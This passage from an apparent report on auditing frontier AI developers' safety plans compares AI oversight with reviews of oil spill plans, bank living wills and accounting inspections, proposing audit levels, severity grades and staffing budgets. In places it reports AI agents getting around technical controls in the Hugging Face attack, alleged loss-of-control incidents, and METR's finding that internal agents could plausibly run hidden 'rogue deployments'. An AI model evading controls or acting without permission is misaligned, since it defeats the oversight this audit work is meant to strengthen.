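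Of the five agreements, only METR's with Anthropic has an announced scope that includes safety practices and risk management as well as models (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). That scope could support a review of the company's plans. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. Each covers one section of the company's own risk assessment, one on misalignment and the other on automated research, so neither is a compliance review.

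An auditor of plans can still use this work. If Apollo finds that monitors missed a model's attempts to get around its safeguards, that is evidence about the detection part of the incident response plan. The auditor has to identify which commitment the finding bears on and check that the models and dates Apollo's work covers fall within the audit. A developer that cited these assessments as proof of compliance would be claiming more than the assessors examined.

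### Two challenges from outside

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the same week the company announced its four agreements. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, misled the public, and created a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. These claims come from one side in a lawsuit and are unproven.

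OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls. It said it was strengthening its controls, better isolating its test environments and investing more in stopping misaligned behaviour quickly. Bonta, by contrast, calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth above safety. Both sides accept that the safeguards failed, so the dispute is largely about what OpenAI knew beforehand and whether its precautions were reasonable.

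An auditor should obtain the list of 80 events and look for each one in OpenAI's incident records. An event that staff recorded and assessed may need no further action, but one missing from the records would suggest a failure of detection or record-keeping. The auditor should not assume that all 80 were critical safety incidents, because an event could show some loss of control without meeting the definition in California's frontier AI law.

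The list may also depend partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The company has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying affected organizations, and the complaint cites at least one OpenAI report. If most of the 80 events came from such disclosures, the list would be a weaker independent check than it appears. Unlike voluntary assessors, the state can issue subpoenas. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, but his office says that the company has not answered its detailed questions and that the full scope of the problem is unknown as a result. The claims described by the Los Angeles Times concern public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a win for the state would not necessarily establish that OpenAI broke its safety framework.

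Journalists and campaigners can also compare a release with the developer's published plan. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because the model might have been able to help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had promised in 2023 to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3, but that the policy in force at the release, which Anthropic had updated on 14 May, contained no such definition.

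Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, it added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for Level 4. Obsolete updated the article, but noted that the current policy lacked the "warning sign evaluations" originally promised, which would show that a model was approaching the threshold. Obsolete had also written that the public version history did not highlight the change, but later clarified that a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

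The complaint does not establish a breach of the policy in force on the day of the release. It identifies a commitment that Anthropic had removed before it would have taken effect. An auditor could go further than Obsolete by asking for the internal record of the change, including who proposed it, who approved it, and whether they already expected the next model to need Level 3.

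## Judging whether the review was sufficient and reporting it

Even with plenty of evidence, an auditor still has to decide what conclusion it supports and how to word that conclusion so readers don't read too much into it. This can go badly, as it did when American regulators approved two oil spill emergency plans that failed in 2010.

### Two plans that regulators approved

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history to that point. The Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator, had approved BP's response plan for the Gulf. Mother Jones (2010) reported that the 583-page plan listed walruses and sea otters among the wildlife at risk, although neither lives there. In its press release *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, PEER, a watchdog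 group of public employees, described a more serious fault: the plan contained nothing on how to cope with a deepwater blowout.

Other companies' plans had the same errors. One small Texas subcontractor had written the plans for five oil companies, according to a press report relayed by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Three of the plans gave a phone number for the same marine scientist, who had died in 2005, and four discussed protecting walruses.

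These errors are good evidence about the review because a reviewer could have found them by calling the phone number or comparing two of the plans. An auditor of AI developers can make the same checks in an afternoon. Critics did choose these examples to embarrass the regulator and the companies, and correcting the errors would not have sealed the well.

The record is fuller for the pipeline that ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010 and released about 840,000 gallons of crude oil. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) had approved the response plan of the pipeline's operator, Enbridge. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, later reconstructed how PHMSA came to approve the plan.

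PHMSA had operators fill in a 16-part questionnaire about their own plans. On 1 April 2010 Enbridge affirmed that it had identified enough equipment and trained personnel for a worst-case spill. One officer read the plan and the answers, asked for nothing further, and approved the plan two weeks later, noting no deficiencies. PHMSA then had the equivalent of one and a half employees for about 450 plans. Nobody more senior checked the officer's work, and the agency did not visit sites or hold unannounced drills to test the plans. The Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did all three for the plans they oversaw.

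After Deepwater Horizon, PHMSA asked pipeline operators to reassess their plans. Enbridge replied on 21 July that its plan was complete, complied with the regulations and was appropriate for a worst-case spill. The pipeline broke four days later. Enbridge's first response team was a crew of four, and none of its first responders reported any training for spills in fast-moving creeks. They placed much of their equipment miles downstream, although it would have been more effective near the rupture. The EPA found nothing in the plan about responding at any particular location.

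The NTSB listed the approval of a deficient plan among the reasons the environmental damage was so severe, along with Enbridge's shortage of trained responders and PHMSA's lack of guidance on what a plan should contain. NTSB chair Deborah Hersman said that leaving too much of the risk assessment to the companies was "tantamount to the fox guarding the henhouse", according to Inside Climate News' *Federal Agency Blames ‘Complete Breakdown of Safety at Enbridge’* (2012).

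More staff would not have solved the whole problem, because a reviewer could do the job correctly and still approve a plan that would not work. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) audited the programme as it stood in late 2013, when PHMSA had hired more reviewers and given them a checklist of 39 criteria. In a sample of eleven approved plans, the reviewers had almost always followed their instructions. But the checklist did too little to confirm that equipment could reach a spill in time, and the regulations did not specify how much equipment was enough. PHMSA also could not reject a plan that met the regulations.

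### Plans written to reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in his book *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argued that organizations write them for disasters they have little experience of and no proven way to control, such as a huge oil spill or a nuclear accident that requires evacuating Long Island. Planners often reason by analogy, treating a very large spill as a bigger version of the small ones crews have cleaned up before. In Clarke's view, the plans mainly serve to persuade regulators and the public that somebody is in control, and the people who write them may well believe it too.

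This argument fits the missing blowout procedure in BP's plan better than it fits Marshall. Enbridge's failures were mostly ordinary and fixable, such as too few people and the wrong training. Even a poor plan can be of some use. The EPA consulted Enbridge's plan in the first phase of the response to find out what resources the company had. Written procedures also give a regulator something to enforce. PHMSA cited Enbridge for 24 violations in 2012, 11 of them for failing to follow the control centre's own procedures.

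Another difficulty with Clarke's argument is that a plan can reassure people and also work. To judge whether a reassuring plan would work, an auditor can ask which of its steps anyone has carried out at the necessary scale. An AI developer may have rolled back a public model many times but never tried to find and stop every copy of a model that was spreading itself. If its plan describes both in the same confident tone, the auditor should separate them in the report.

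### The four AI Assurance Levels

The table sets out the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. Their feasibility estimates date from January 2026, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | A claim it could support | Feasibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system through an interface; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | "In three weeks of testing we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" | Already possible | $300,000–$600,000 |
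| 2, moderate | Months; partial view of models' internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | "We reproduced the company's capability tests, and staff followed the release procedure for this model" | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
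| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "The company has made no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | "The company is keeping to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

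The estimates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon. The second level should be feasible now, according to the same timetable. METR's access at Anthropic includes much of what that level requires, but METR's published reviews are not second-level audits of a safety plan.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as the minimum for frontier AI because evaluators can already do it, and because even a short outside check provides evidence that a self-assessment can't. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They suggest this group could include, for example, any company that in the past year built a system within three months of the state of the art. In general, they argue that more assurance is justified where an audit's mistakes would do more harm, or where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

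The first level is a poor fit for an audit of a safety plan. It can reveal glaring gaps between a company's policies and its other documents, but Brundage and colleagues say it cannot detect gaps between documents and practice, which are the main concern of a compliance review. They also concede that people in some other fields would not call such a short engagement an audit. A large frontier developer in Illinois that commissioned a first-level audit would get a report on only one system, although its legal duties apply to the whole company. Anyone commissioning a compliance audit should therefore ask for the second level.

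An auditor can need less access to establish a breach than to rule one out. One dated email showing that the developer released a model before its safety tests is enough to establish a breach, whatever the level of the audit. To conclude that no model was released early, the auditor needs a complete list of releases and a way to check it. The report should therefore give a level for each conclusion, since a single level for the whole report could make a well-supported finding of a breach look tentative or a poorly supported finding of compliance look reliable.

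### Limited and reasonable assurance in financial auditing

Financial auditors work with two main levels of assurance. An audit of annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The auditor assesses where errors are likely, tests controls, examines underlying records and confirms some balances with outsiders such as banks. The auditor then gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly presented "in all material respects".

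A review gives limited assurance. The reviewer mostly questions management and looks for figures that don't make sense, such as profits that rise while sales fall. American public companies have their quarterly accounts reviewed and their annual accounts audited. The reviewer states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts need material changes.

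For an AI developer, a positive opinion might be that staff followed the incident response plan in all material respects during 2028. The limited version would be that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest otherwise, which can be true even if the auditor looked at very little. Treating that as proof that staff followed the plan would repeat a mistake Enbridge's control room made on the morning after the rupture. According to the NTSB, staff there took the lack of calls from the public as evidence that the pipeline was intact, although their own instruments showed signs of a leak.

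The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on what counts as "material". Financial auditors can set a sum of money below which an error wouldn't change a reader's decision. There is no agreed equivalent for safety, so an auditor who uses the word in a report on an AI developer has to define it.

When a company withholds evidence, a financial auditor may qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors go further and draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification. That would discourage obstruction, but it could also turn a dispute over trade secrets into an adverse finding about safety. An auditor can get much of the same deterrent effect by declining to give a favourable conclusion on the matter the withheld evidence concerns.

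### Seven tests of an audit report

The review of Enbridge's plan fell short in at least seven ways, and each suggests a question a reader can ask about an audit of an AI developer.

| Test | Question for the reader | What happened before or after Marshall |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which duties and systems did the auditor examine, and what did they leave out? | PHMSA reviewed the document but not the company's ability to carry it out |
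| Benchmark | Which version of which text did the auditor apply? | The regulator gave little guidance, so the reviewer relied on professional judgment |
| Evidence | Which conclusions rest on self-reports? | The company vouched for its own readiness in a questionnaire |
| Sample | How many items did the auditor check, from what list, and who chose them? | The reviewer did not test the plan at any location |
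| Competence | Who did the work, what were they qualified to judge, and who checked it? | One officer decided, with no second review |
| Date | What period does the evidence cover, and when did the auditor stop collecting it? | Operators had to resubmit plans only every five years, or after a significant change |
| Lapse | Which events would make the conclusion invalid? | Even after the spill, PHMSA intended to wait until Enbridge renewed or amended its plan |

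The audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation also fails the date test. The evaluators did their background research in autumn 2013 and finished their analysis by spring 2014, but the department didn't publish the report until June 2017. By then the programme had changed so much that PHMSA had to add an update. The report disclosed these dates and changes, so readers could allow for them. An audit of an AI developer that took as long would probably describe models the company had already withdrawn.

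Even a prompt report can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to specify the conditions it depends on, such as a model version or a safety setting, and to expire automatically when one of them changes. They suggest checking slow-moving matters such as governance and incident response once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring a system's settings continuously. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. For an incident response plan, reasonable triggers would be a new version of the plan, a different monitoring system, the departure of the person with authority to stop a model, or any critical safety incident.

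### An invented report that fails the tests

Suppose that an auditor publishes this summary about Larkspur, an imaginary developer:

> We assessed whether Larkspur followed its safety framework during 2028. We read the framework and related policies, interviewed four senior managers and examined 30 incident records that the company supplied. Managers told us that engineers regularly test the rollback procedure. Staff escalated two incidents late, and management has corrected the cause. Our team has many years of experience in technology assurance. In our opinion, Larkspur substantially complied with its framework.

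The opinion covers the whole framework, but most of the work concerned incidents. A reader can't tell whether the auditor looked at capability tests or the security of model weights. The summary doesn't identify the version of the framework, so Larkspur could have dropped a commitment in July that it had been breaking since January. The claim about rollback tests and the claim that management fixed the cause of the delays are both self-reports, and the auditor seems to have checked neither.

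The 30 records are also hard to interpret without knowing how they were chosen. If the auditor drew them at random, the two late escalations give a rough idea of how common delays were. If Larkspur picked them, delays could have been much more common than the sample suggests. "Technology assurance" could mean experience with payroll software rather than AI. The summary doesn't include the date the work ended or any event that would make the opinion lapse. It also doesn't define "substantially", which matters because one of the late escalations might have involved an agent loose on the internet.

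Larkspur may have complied fully. The tests show only that this summary gives a reader little reason to believe it. With more work, the auditor might have written:

> Under version 4 of the framework, staff escalated 28 of 30 incidents on time in 2028. We drew the 30 at random from a list of 204, which we had checked against raw alerts. In one of the late cases, an agent had internet access for nine hours before anyone with the authority to stop it found out. We timed one rollback at 3 hours 20 minutes, within the four-hour limit. Larkspur did not let us see its inventory of model weights, so we draw no conclusion about their security. We finished work on 2 February 2029. These findings lapse if Larkspur changes its framework or monitoring system, or has another critical safety incident.

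This version is more useful even though it contains no overall verdict. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to say whether the developer substantially complied, and an auditor with these findings might well decide that it did not.

### Grading a deficiency

Homewood and colleagues describe several scales for compliance, including pass or fail and a three-step scale of compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. These scales measure how far the developer departed from its commitment. Readers also need to know how much the departure matters, because a short delay in stopping a dangerous agent may matter more than a year's delay in updating a policy.

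The PCAOB's standards on internal control are a good model for grading the severity of faults. Under them, a fault is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch a material error in time. It is a significant deficiency if it is less severe but still deserves the attention of those overseeing the company's financial reporting. The grade depends on the errors the fault could allow, so an auditor can find a material weakness in a company whose accounts are correct.

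Enbridge shows why this matters for safety. Its rules required staff to shut the pipeline down if they could not explain an alarm within ten minutes. One operator told the NTSB that staff had become used to exceeding the limit, usually because they blamed the alarms on harmless gaps in the column of oil. An auditor who graded each lapse by the harm it caused might have called all these earlier lapses minor. On 26 July staff broke the rule twice while restarting the ruptured pipeline, and pumped out more oil each time.

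An auditor of an AI developer could adapt the PCAOB's approach like this:

| Grade | Criterion | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The developer missed a detail, but the control still did its job | Staff filed a complete incident review ten days late | Correction before the next audit |
| Significant | A control failed, but another would probably have caught the problem | The engineer on call could not stop a model, but a deputy on the same shift could | A deadline of perhaps 30 days, and a re-test by the auditor |
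| Critical | There is a reasonable possibility that nobody would detect or stop a catastrophic failure in time | Nobody on duty at weekends can stop a training run | Immediate notice to the board, a pause in the affected activity, and a successful re-test before it resumes |
| Undetermined | The auditor could not get enough evidence to decide | The developer withheld its inventory of model weights | A deadline for access, and no favourable conclusion until then |

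Several smaller faults can add up to a critical one. A slow monitor, an incomplete duty roster and an untested rollback might each be tolerable alone, but together they could let an attack run all weekend.

The auditor should show the developer the draft findings before settling the grades, because reviewers make mistakes and a wrong finding of noncompliance can unfairly harm a company. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the developer correct factual errors and supply missing evidence at fixed points, and keeping its objections on record. The auditor should also log every grade change and the reason for it, so that a regulator can check whether a finding was downgraded from "critical" to "significant" because of new evidence or because the client complained.

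### What should follow a finding

Accepting a letter that promises a fix is the weakest way to close a finding. PHMSA required more before it let Enbridge restart the Marshall pipeline. Enbridge submitted a restart plan on 9 August 2010, and PHMSA rejected it the next day because it lacked technical detail. The NTSB records that the agency insisted on at least four excavations to inspect the pipe and a water pressure test. Enbridge finished these on 30 August and revised its plan again in September. PHMSA then let the line restart in stages, at reduced pressure, from 27 September.

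An AI auditor could follow the same steps after a critical finding. The developer would have to show that it had fixed the problem, for instance by stopping a training run within the promised time on a weekend. If the developer passed, it could resume with a smaller run or a limited release before returning to normal operations.

Homewood and colleagues consider three policies on delays after a finding of noncompliance. The developer can proceed without delay, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. They suggest the first policy for a minimal review and the second for more ambitious ones. The third would give the developer the strongest incentive to fix every fault, but it could delay a release over a missing signature and turn staff against the audit.

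The second option has a loophole, because Homewood and colleagues would let the developer act only on the findings it agrees with, and a developer facing an expensive delay has a reason to disagree. It would be better for the developer and the auditor to agree before the review which grades and areas will trigger a delay, and for a board committee or an outside arbitrator to settle disputes quickly. Pressure to release a model can also lead to a hasty repair, so the auditor should choose the re-test and not announce its details in advance.

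Penalties are slower. PHMSA proposed nearly $3.7 million in penalties against Enbridge in July 2012, almost two years after the spill. That was about half a percent of the estimated $767 million the clean-up had cost by then. In Illinois, too, the attorney general could take a long time to obtain a fine. Penalties make the most sense for developers that conceal a fault, miss an agreed deadline or repeat a breach. If a developer could expect the same fine whether it reported a fault promptly or hid it, its staff would have less reason to be open with the auditor.

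The contract should let the auditor take a critical finding straight to the board without waiting for the annual report. If the developer doesn't act within a few days, the contract should also let the auditor report the finding to the authorities.

### What to publish

To apply the seven tests, the public needs to know the version of the plan, the dates, the systems the auditor left out, the size and origin of each sample, the grade of each finding and whether a re-test has confirmed the repair. None of this normally helps an attacker. The public version of the report should leave out ways to evade a monitor, the location of model weights, unrepaired vulnerabilities and the names of staff who gave evidence.

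Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators. Other employees could see a lightly redacted copy, and the public a standardized summary. If the company writes the summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair. This would make it harder for a developer to publish only the favourable findings from a mixed report.

There is a reasonable case for more secrecy. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may be more open with reviewers when the findings will stay private, and that the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps the results of its power plant reviews confidential. The plant's operator can disclose that a review took place. But nuclear plants also have public regulators with their own inspectors. If an AI developer without that oversight announced only that a review had happened, people would be reassured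 without learning what it found. In Illinois, the developer can't keep the results entirely confidential, because it must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Publishing the plans themselves also lets outsiders catch what the official reviewer missed. PEER found the reference to walruses by reading BP's plan, though only after the Deepwater Horizon spill. In January 2012, after the Marshall spill, Congress required PHMSA to provide pipeline response plans to anyone who asked in writing.

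### False reassurance and the effect of expecting an audit

A favourable report on a dangerous developer could be worse than no report if it leads customers, officials or the company's own board to relax. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors have a commercial reason to be lenient with large clients they want to keep. Auditors also have reputations to protect, but that helps only if someone discovers their mistakes. Because catastrophes are rare, a bad auditor could collect fees for years before that happens.

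However, some research suggests that people work better when they expect an audit. Homewood and colleagues also cite studies in which audits made employees feel more accountable to colleagues and managers. An engineer at an AI company could plausibly keep better incident records if an outsider might read them. There is weaker evidence that this makes a catastrophe less likely, because people tend to improve what they expect the auditor to check. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which staff change their habits only while a review is near.

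In 2003 and again in 2006, the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, examined how Enbridge looked after its pipelines. In 2006 it found that the groups responsible were working semi-independently and not clearly sharing what they knew. Canada's National Energy Board found much the same in 2008 and told Enbridge to take better account of cracks caused by metal fatigue. Enbridge sent the board a corrective action plan in February 2009. About a year and a half later, the Marshall pipeline failed because of corrosion fatigue cracks.

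The inspectors had identified an important part of the problem, but the company did not fix it in time. This case suggests that an expected audit improves safety mainly when somebody checks the repairs. It can't show that inspections fail in general, since nobody counts the pipelines that stayed intact because of them. Expecting an audit probably helps most with routine controls, such as duty rosters and release approvals, where an auditor can easily see a lapse. False reassurance is the greater danger for rare events such as loss of control, where a developer can pass every audit and still fail in the first real emergency.

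A regulator can reduce that danger by refusing to accept as an audit any report that fails the seven tests. The developer would then have to pay for more work before it could say it had passed.

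## Staffing the audits, and whether few developers make them workable

One argument for auditing AI developers is that the laws cover few of them. A food safety agency may have thousands of kitchens to inspect, while a frontier AI regulator has perhaps eight companies and could have each one reviewed every year. Whether the audits are workable also depends on how much work each audit takes and who is available to do it.

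### How many developers the laws cover

There seems to be no official list of covered developers, and companies seldom disclose how much computing they used to train a model. In 2025, *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the California bill, named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but that count is now out of date.

A rough estimate from public information is that five to eight of the twelve developers whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025 meet both of the Illinois thresholds, for computing and revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI very probably meet both. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA have more than enough revenue, but it is unclear whether each has trained a large enough model of its own. Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver are probably below the computing threshold. All eight possible companies are American, though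 some of the large Chinese technology companies could add to the count.

The number of developers subject to audits is small partly because legislators chose thresholds that few companies meet. Some developers that don't meet them could still build dangerous models. For example, a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would not need an audit under the Illinois law, however capable its models were.

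California's law has no express exemption for foreign developers, and JD Supra expects California to apply it to companies that sell AI products in the state. Enforcement would be much harder against a developer with no staff or assets in the United States, and one that gives its model away may not have customers there either. Openly released models can also fall below the American computing threshold. Meta said it trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is well below that threshold but above the European one, so the European Commission probably has more developers to oversee.

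The number of covered developers will also change. *SB 53 FAQs* puts the cost of a training run at the threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, which a company with $500 million in revenue might afford. If computing gets cheaper, more companies will qualify. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, according to JD Supra. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by rule. Higher thresholds would keep the workload manageable by leaving more developers unaudited.

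### An illustrative budget

Recent work at AI developers gives some basis for estimating the effort an audit would take. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

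The table uses these three figures where they fit. Everything else in it is an assumption, including the number of interviews and records. Each level of audit includes the work of the levels listed above it.

| Level | Work at one developer | Assumption | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Read the plans, earlier versions and legal requirements | 2 people for 5 days | 10 |
| | Question the developer and check its answers | 2 people for 5 days | 10 |
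| | Write the report and have a second reviewer check it | 2 people for 5 days | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **30** |
| Controls audit | Agree on the controls and check that lists of records are complete | 2 people for 10 days | 20 |
| | Interview staff | 25 interviews, 1 person-day each | 25 |
| | Examine incident records | 60 records, half a day each | 30 |
| | Examine model releases | 10 releases, 2 days each | 20 |
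| | Attack part of the monitoring | 1 person for 3 weeks, as METR did | 15 |
| | Run a table-top exercise and a timed drill | 3 people for 5 days | 15 |
| | Grade the findings, hear objections and write the report | 5 people for 7 days | 35 |
| **Total, with paper review** | | | **190** |
| Audit with technical testing | Investigate how models behave in training and internal use | 6 people full-time for 4 months of 21 days, as in Apollo's pilot | 504 |
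| | Test two dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and biology | 2 people for 20 days on each | 80 |
| | Write up the technical findings | 3 people for 10 days | 30 |
| **Total, with both other levels** | | | **804** |

If one person works 220 days a year, the totals for the industry are modest:

| Level | Person-days for 5 developers | Person-days for 8 developers | Full-time staff for 8 developers |
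|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 150 | 240 | 1.1 |
| Controls audit | 950 | 1,520 | 6.9 |
| Audit with technical testing | 4,020 | 6,432 | 29.2 |

At an assumed $2,000 per person-day, a controls audit would cost $380,000 and an audit with technical testing about $1.6 million, excluding computing costs. The estimate for the controls audit may be too low, since Brundage and colleagues estimate $1 million or more for their second assurance level, which a compliance audit needs, although that level includes some technical work. Even if the true cost were three times as high, eight companies of this size could easily afford it.

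The budget assumes one audit a year, but developers make major changes much more often. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". If each developer makes six major changes a year, such as a new model or monitoring system, and the auditor has to repeat a fifth of the controls audit after each one, that would add 228 person-days per developer. The staff needed for eight controls audits would rise from about 7 to about 15.

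Investigating serious incidents could add even more work. Mother Jones reports that three researchers spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, a total of 18 person-days, and still could not analyse all the material themselves. California's lawsuit alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI. Spending 18 person-days on each would take 1,440 person-days, almost as many as the controls audits of all eight developers. Most of the 80 presumably need far less attention than the Hugging Face attack, but an auditor would have to look at each one to find out.

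METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best evidence that a small team can cover several developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

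METR therefore covered at least half of the developers on the rough list in one exercise, but it assessed only one kind of risk and did not check whether each company followed its safety framework. METR also expected its conclusion to go out of date quickly, warning that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

### Eight banks and their living wills

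The closest precedent comes from banking. Since the financial crisis, American law has required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. Like an AI developer's incident response plan, a living will is a company's own account of how it would handle an emergency it has probably never faced. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) publish guidance on what the plans should contain and review them jointly. If both agencies find that a plan is not credible, the bank has to fix it or face restrictions on its business.

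The agencies put eight American banks in the group with the most demanding reviews, so the number of firms is about the same as in frontier AI. The agencies' announcements show how long the reviews took:

| Plans filed | Findings announced | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | April 2016 | Over 9 months | Both agencies found five of the eight plans not credible |
| July 2017 | December 2017 | Over 5 months | Less serious weaknesses in four plans |
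| July 2019 | December 2019 | Over 5 months | Less serious weaknesses in six |
| July 2021 | November 2022 | Almost 17 months | A less serious weakness in one |
| July 2023 | June 2024 | Almost 12 months | Weaknesses in four; the agencies disagreed about how serious Citigroup's was |

The five plans that failed in April 2016 came from Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible. The two expert agencies had the same guidance and the same documents, but disagreed about a quarter of the banks. Problems in the plans included uncertainty about whether a bank could get cash to the subsidiaries that would need it, and unclear triggers for the board to act. Vague triggers are also among the most common faults in AI developers' plans.

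The banks had until October 2016 to correct the faults, and four of the five did. Wells Fargo corrected only one of its three, so in December the agencies barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank companies. It passed the following April. Over several rounds, banks simplified their corporate structures, held more cash where a failing subsidiary would need it, and wrote clearer triggers. The reviews produced these changes probably because the agencies could restrict a bank's growth, a power an Illinois auditor doesn't have.

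Even with thousands of employees, the two agencies also found yearly reviews of eight firms too frequent. Under the original law, banks were supposed to file every year, but the reviews took so long that a bank could be due to file again before it had worked through the last set of comments. Under a 2019 rule, the largest banks file every two years, alternating between a full plan and a narrower one.

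AI audits would not necessarily take as long. Living wills can run to thousands of pages and cover subsidiaries in many countries, while most AI safety frameworks can be read in an afternoon. But an AI developer might have replaced its model by the time a finding arrives nine months later, whereas a bank's structure changes slowly enough for the finding to still be useful.

The reviews also don't prove that the plans would work, because none of the eight banks has had to use one. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. An AI developer's leaders might also abandon their plan in an emergency, which is a good reason to test it in drills.

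### Inspecting every large accounting firm

The accounting firms that the PCAOB inspects every year are also few, around a dozen. The board can easily cover that many firms, but at each of the four largest it reviews only some 50 to 60 audits a year, out of the hundreds or more that the firm performs.

The inspections are expensive even so. The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million, which also paid for setting standards, enforcement and inspections of smaller firms. After two decades of inspections, its staff reported that in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not obtained enough evidence for its opinion. The figure for the four largest firms was 20 percent. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates across all audits are probably lower. A regulator could similarly review every AI developer each year and still miss most of what goes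 on inside the companies.

### Who is available to do the work

Auditing eight developers, with technical testing, would take about 29 full-time people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, who already have other work, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had 20 employees, including its founder, in March 2024, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR has more than doubled in two and a half years, which is fast for a research organization, but over the same period developers released many more models and began running large numbers of agents inside their own companies.

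Funding is growing faster than staff. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reports. Under the budget above, $71 million would pay for more than five years of audits with technical testing at eight developers. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, received more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

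Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. METR had been more positive in its June progress report, which described strong interest from candidates and several good hires. Both could be true if plenty of people apply but few have the necessary skills. The developers also compete for those people, and can offer them shares.

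Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed independent verifiers, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Most of them test models, but a controls audit also needs people who can examine records, interview staff and assess a duty roster. Large accounting and consulting firms have many such people, so joint teams of these firms and the testing organizations may be the quickest way to find enough auditors. For the controls audit alone, the shortage may be mostly of people who can lead the technical parts.

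Part of the shortage is a lack of time. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some evaluators said they now had days instead of weeks, and others described sharing a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reaching its usage limit. Developers could solve both problems by giving existing evaluators longer access, but hiring more evaluators would not solve either.

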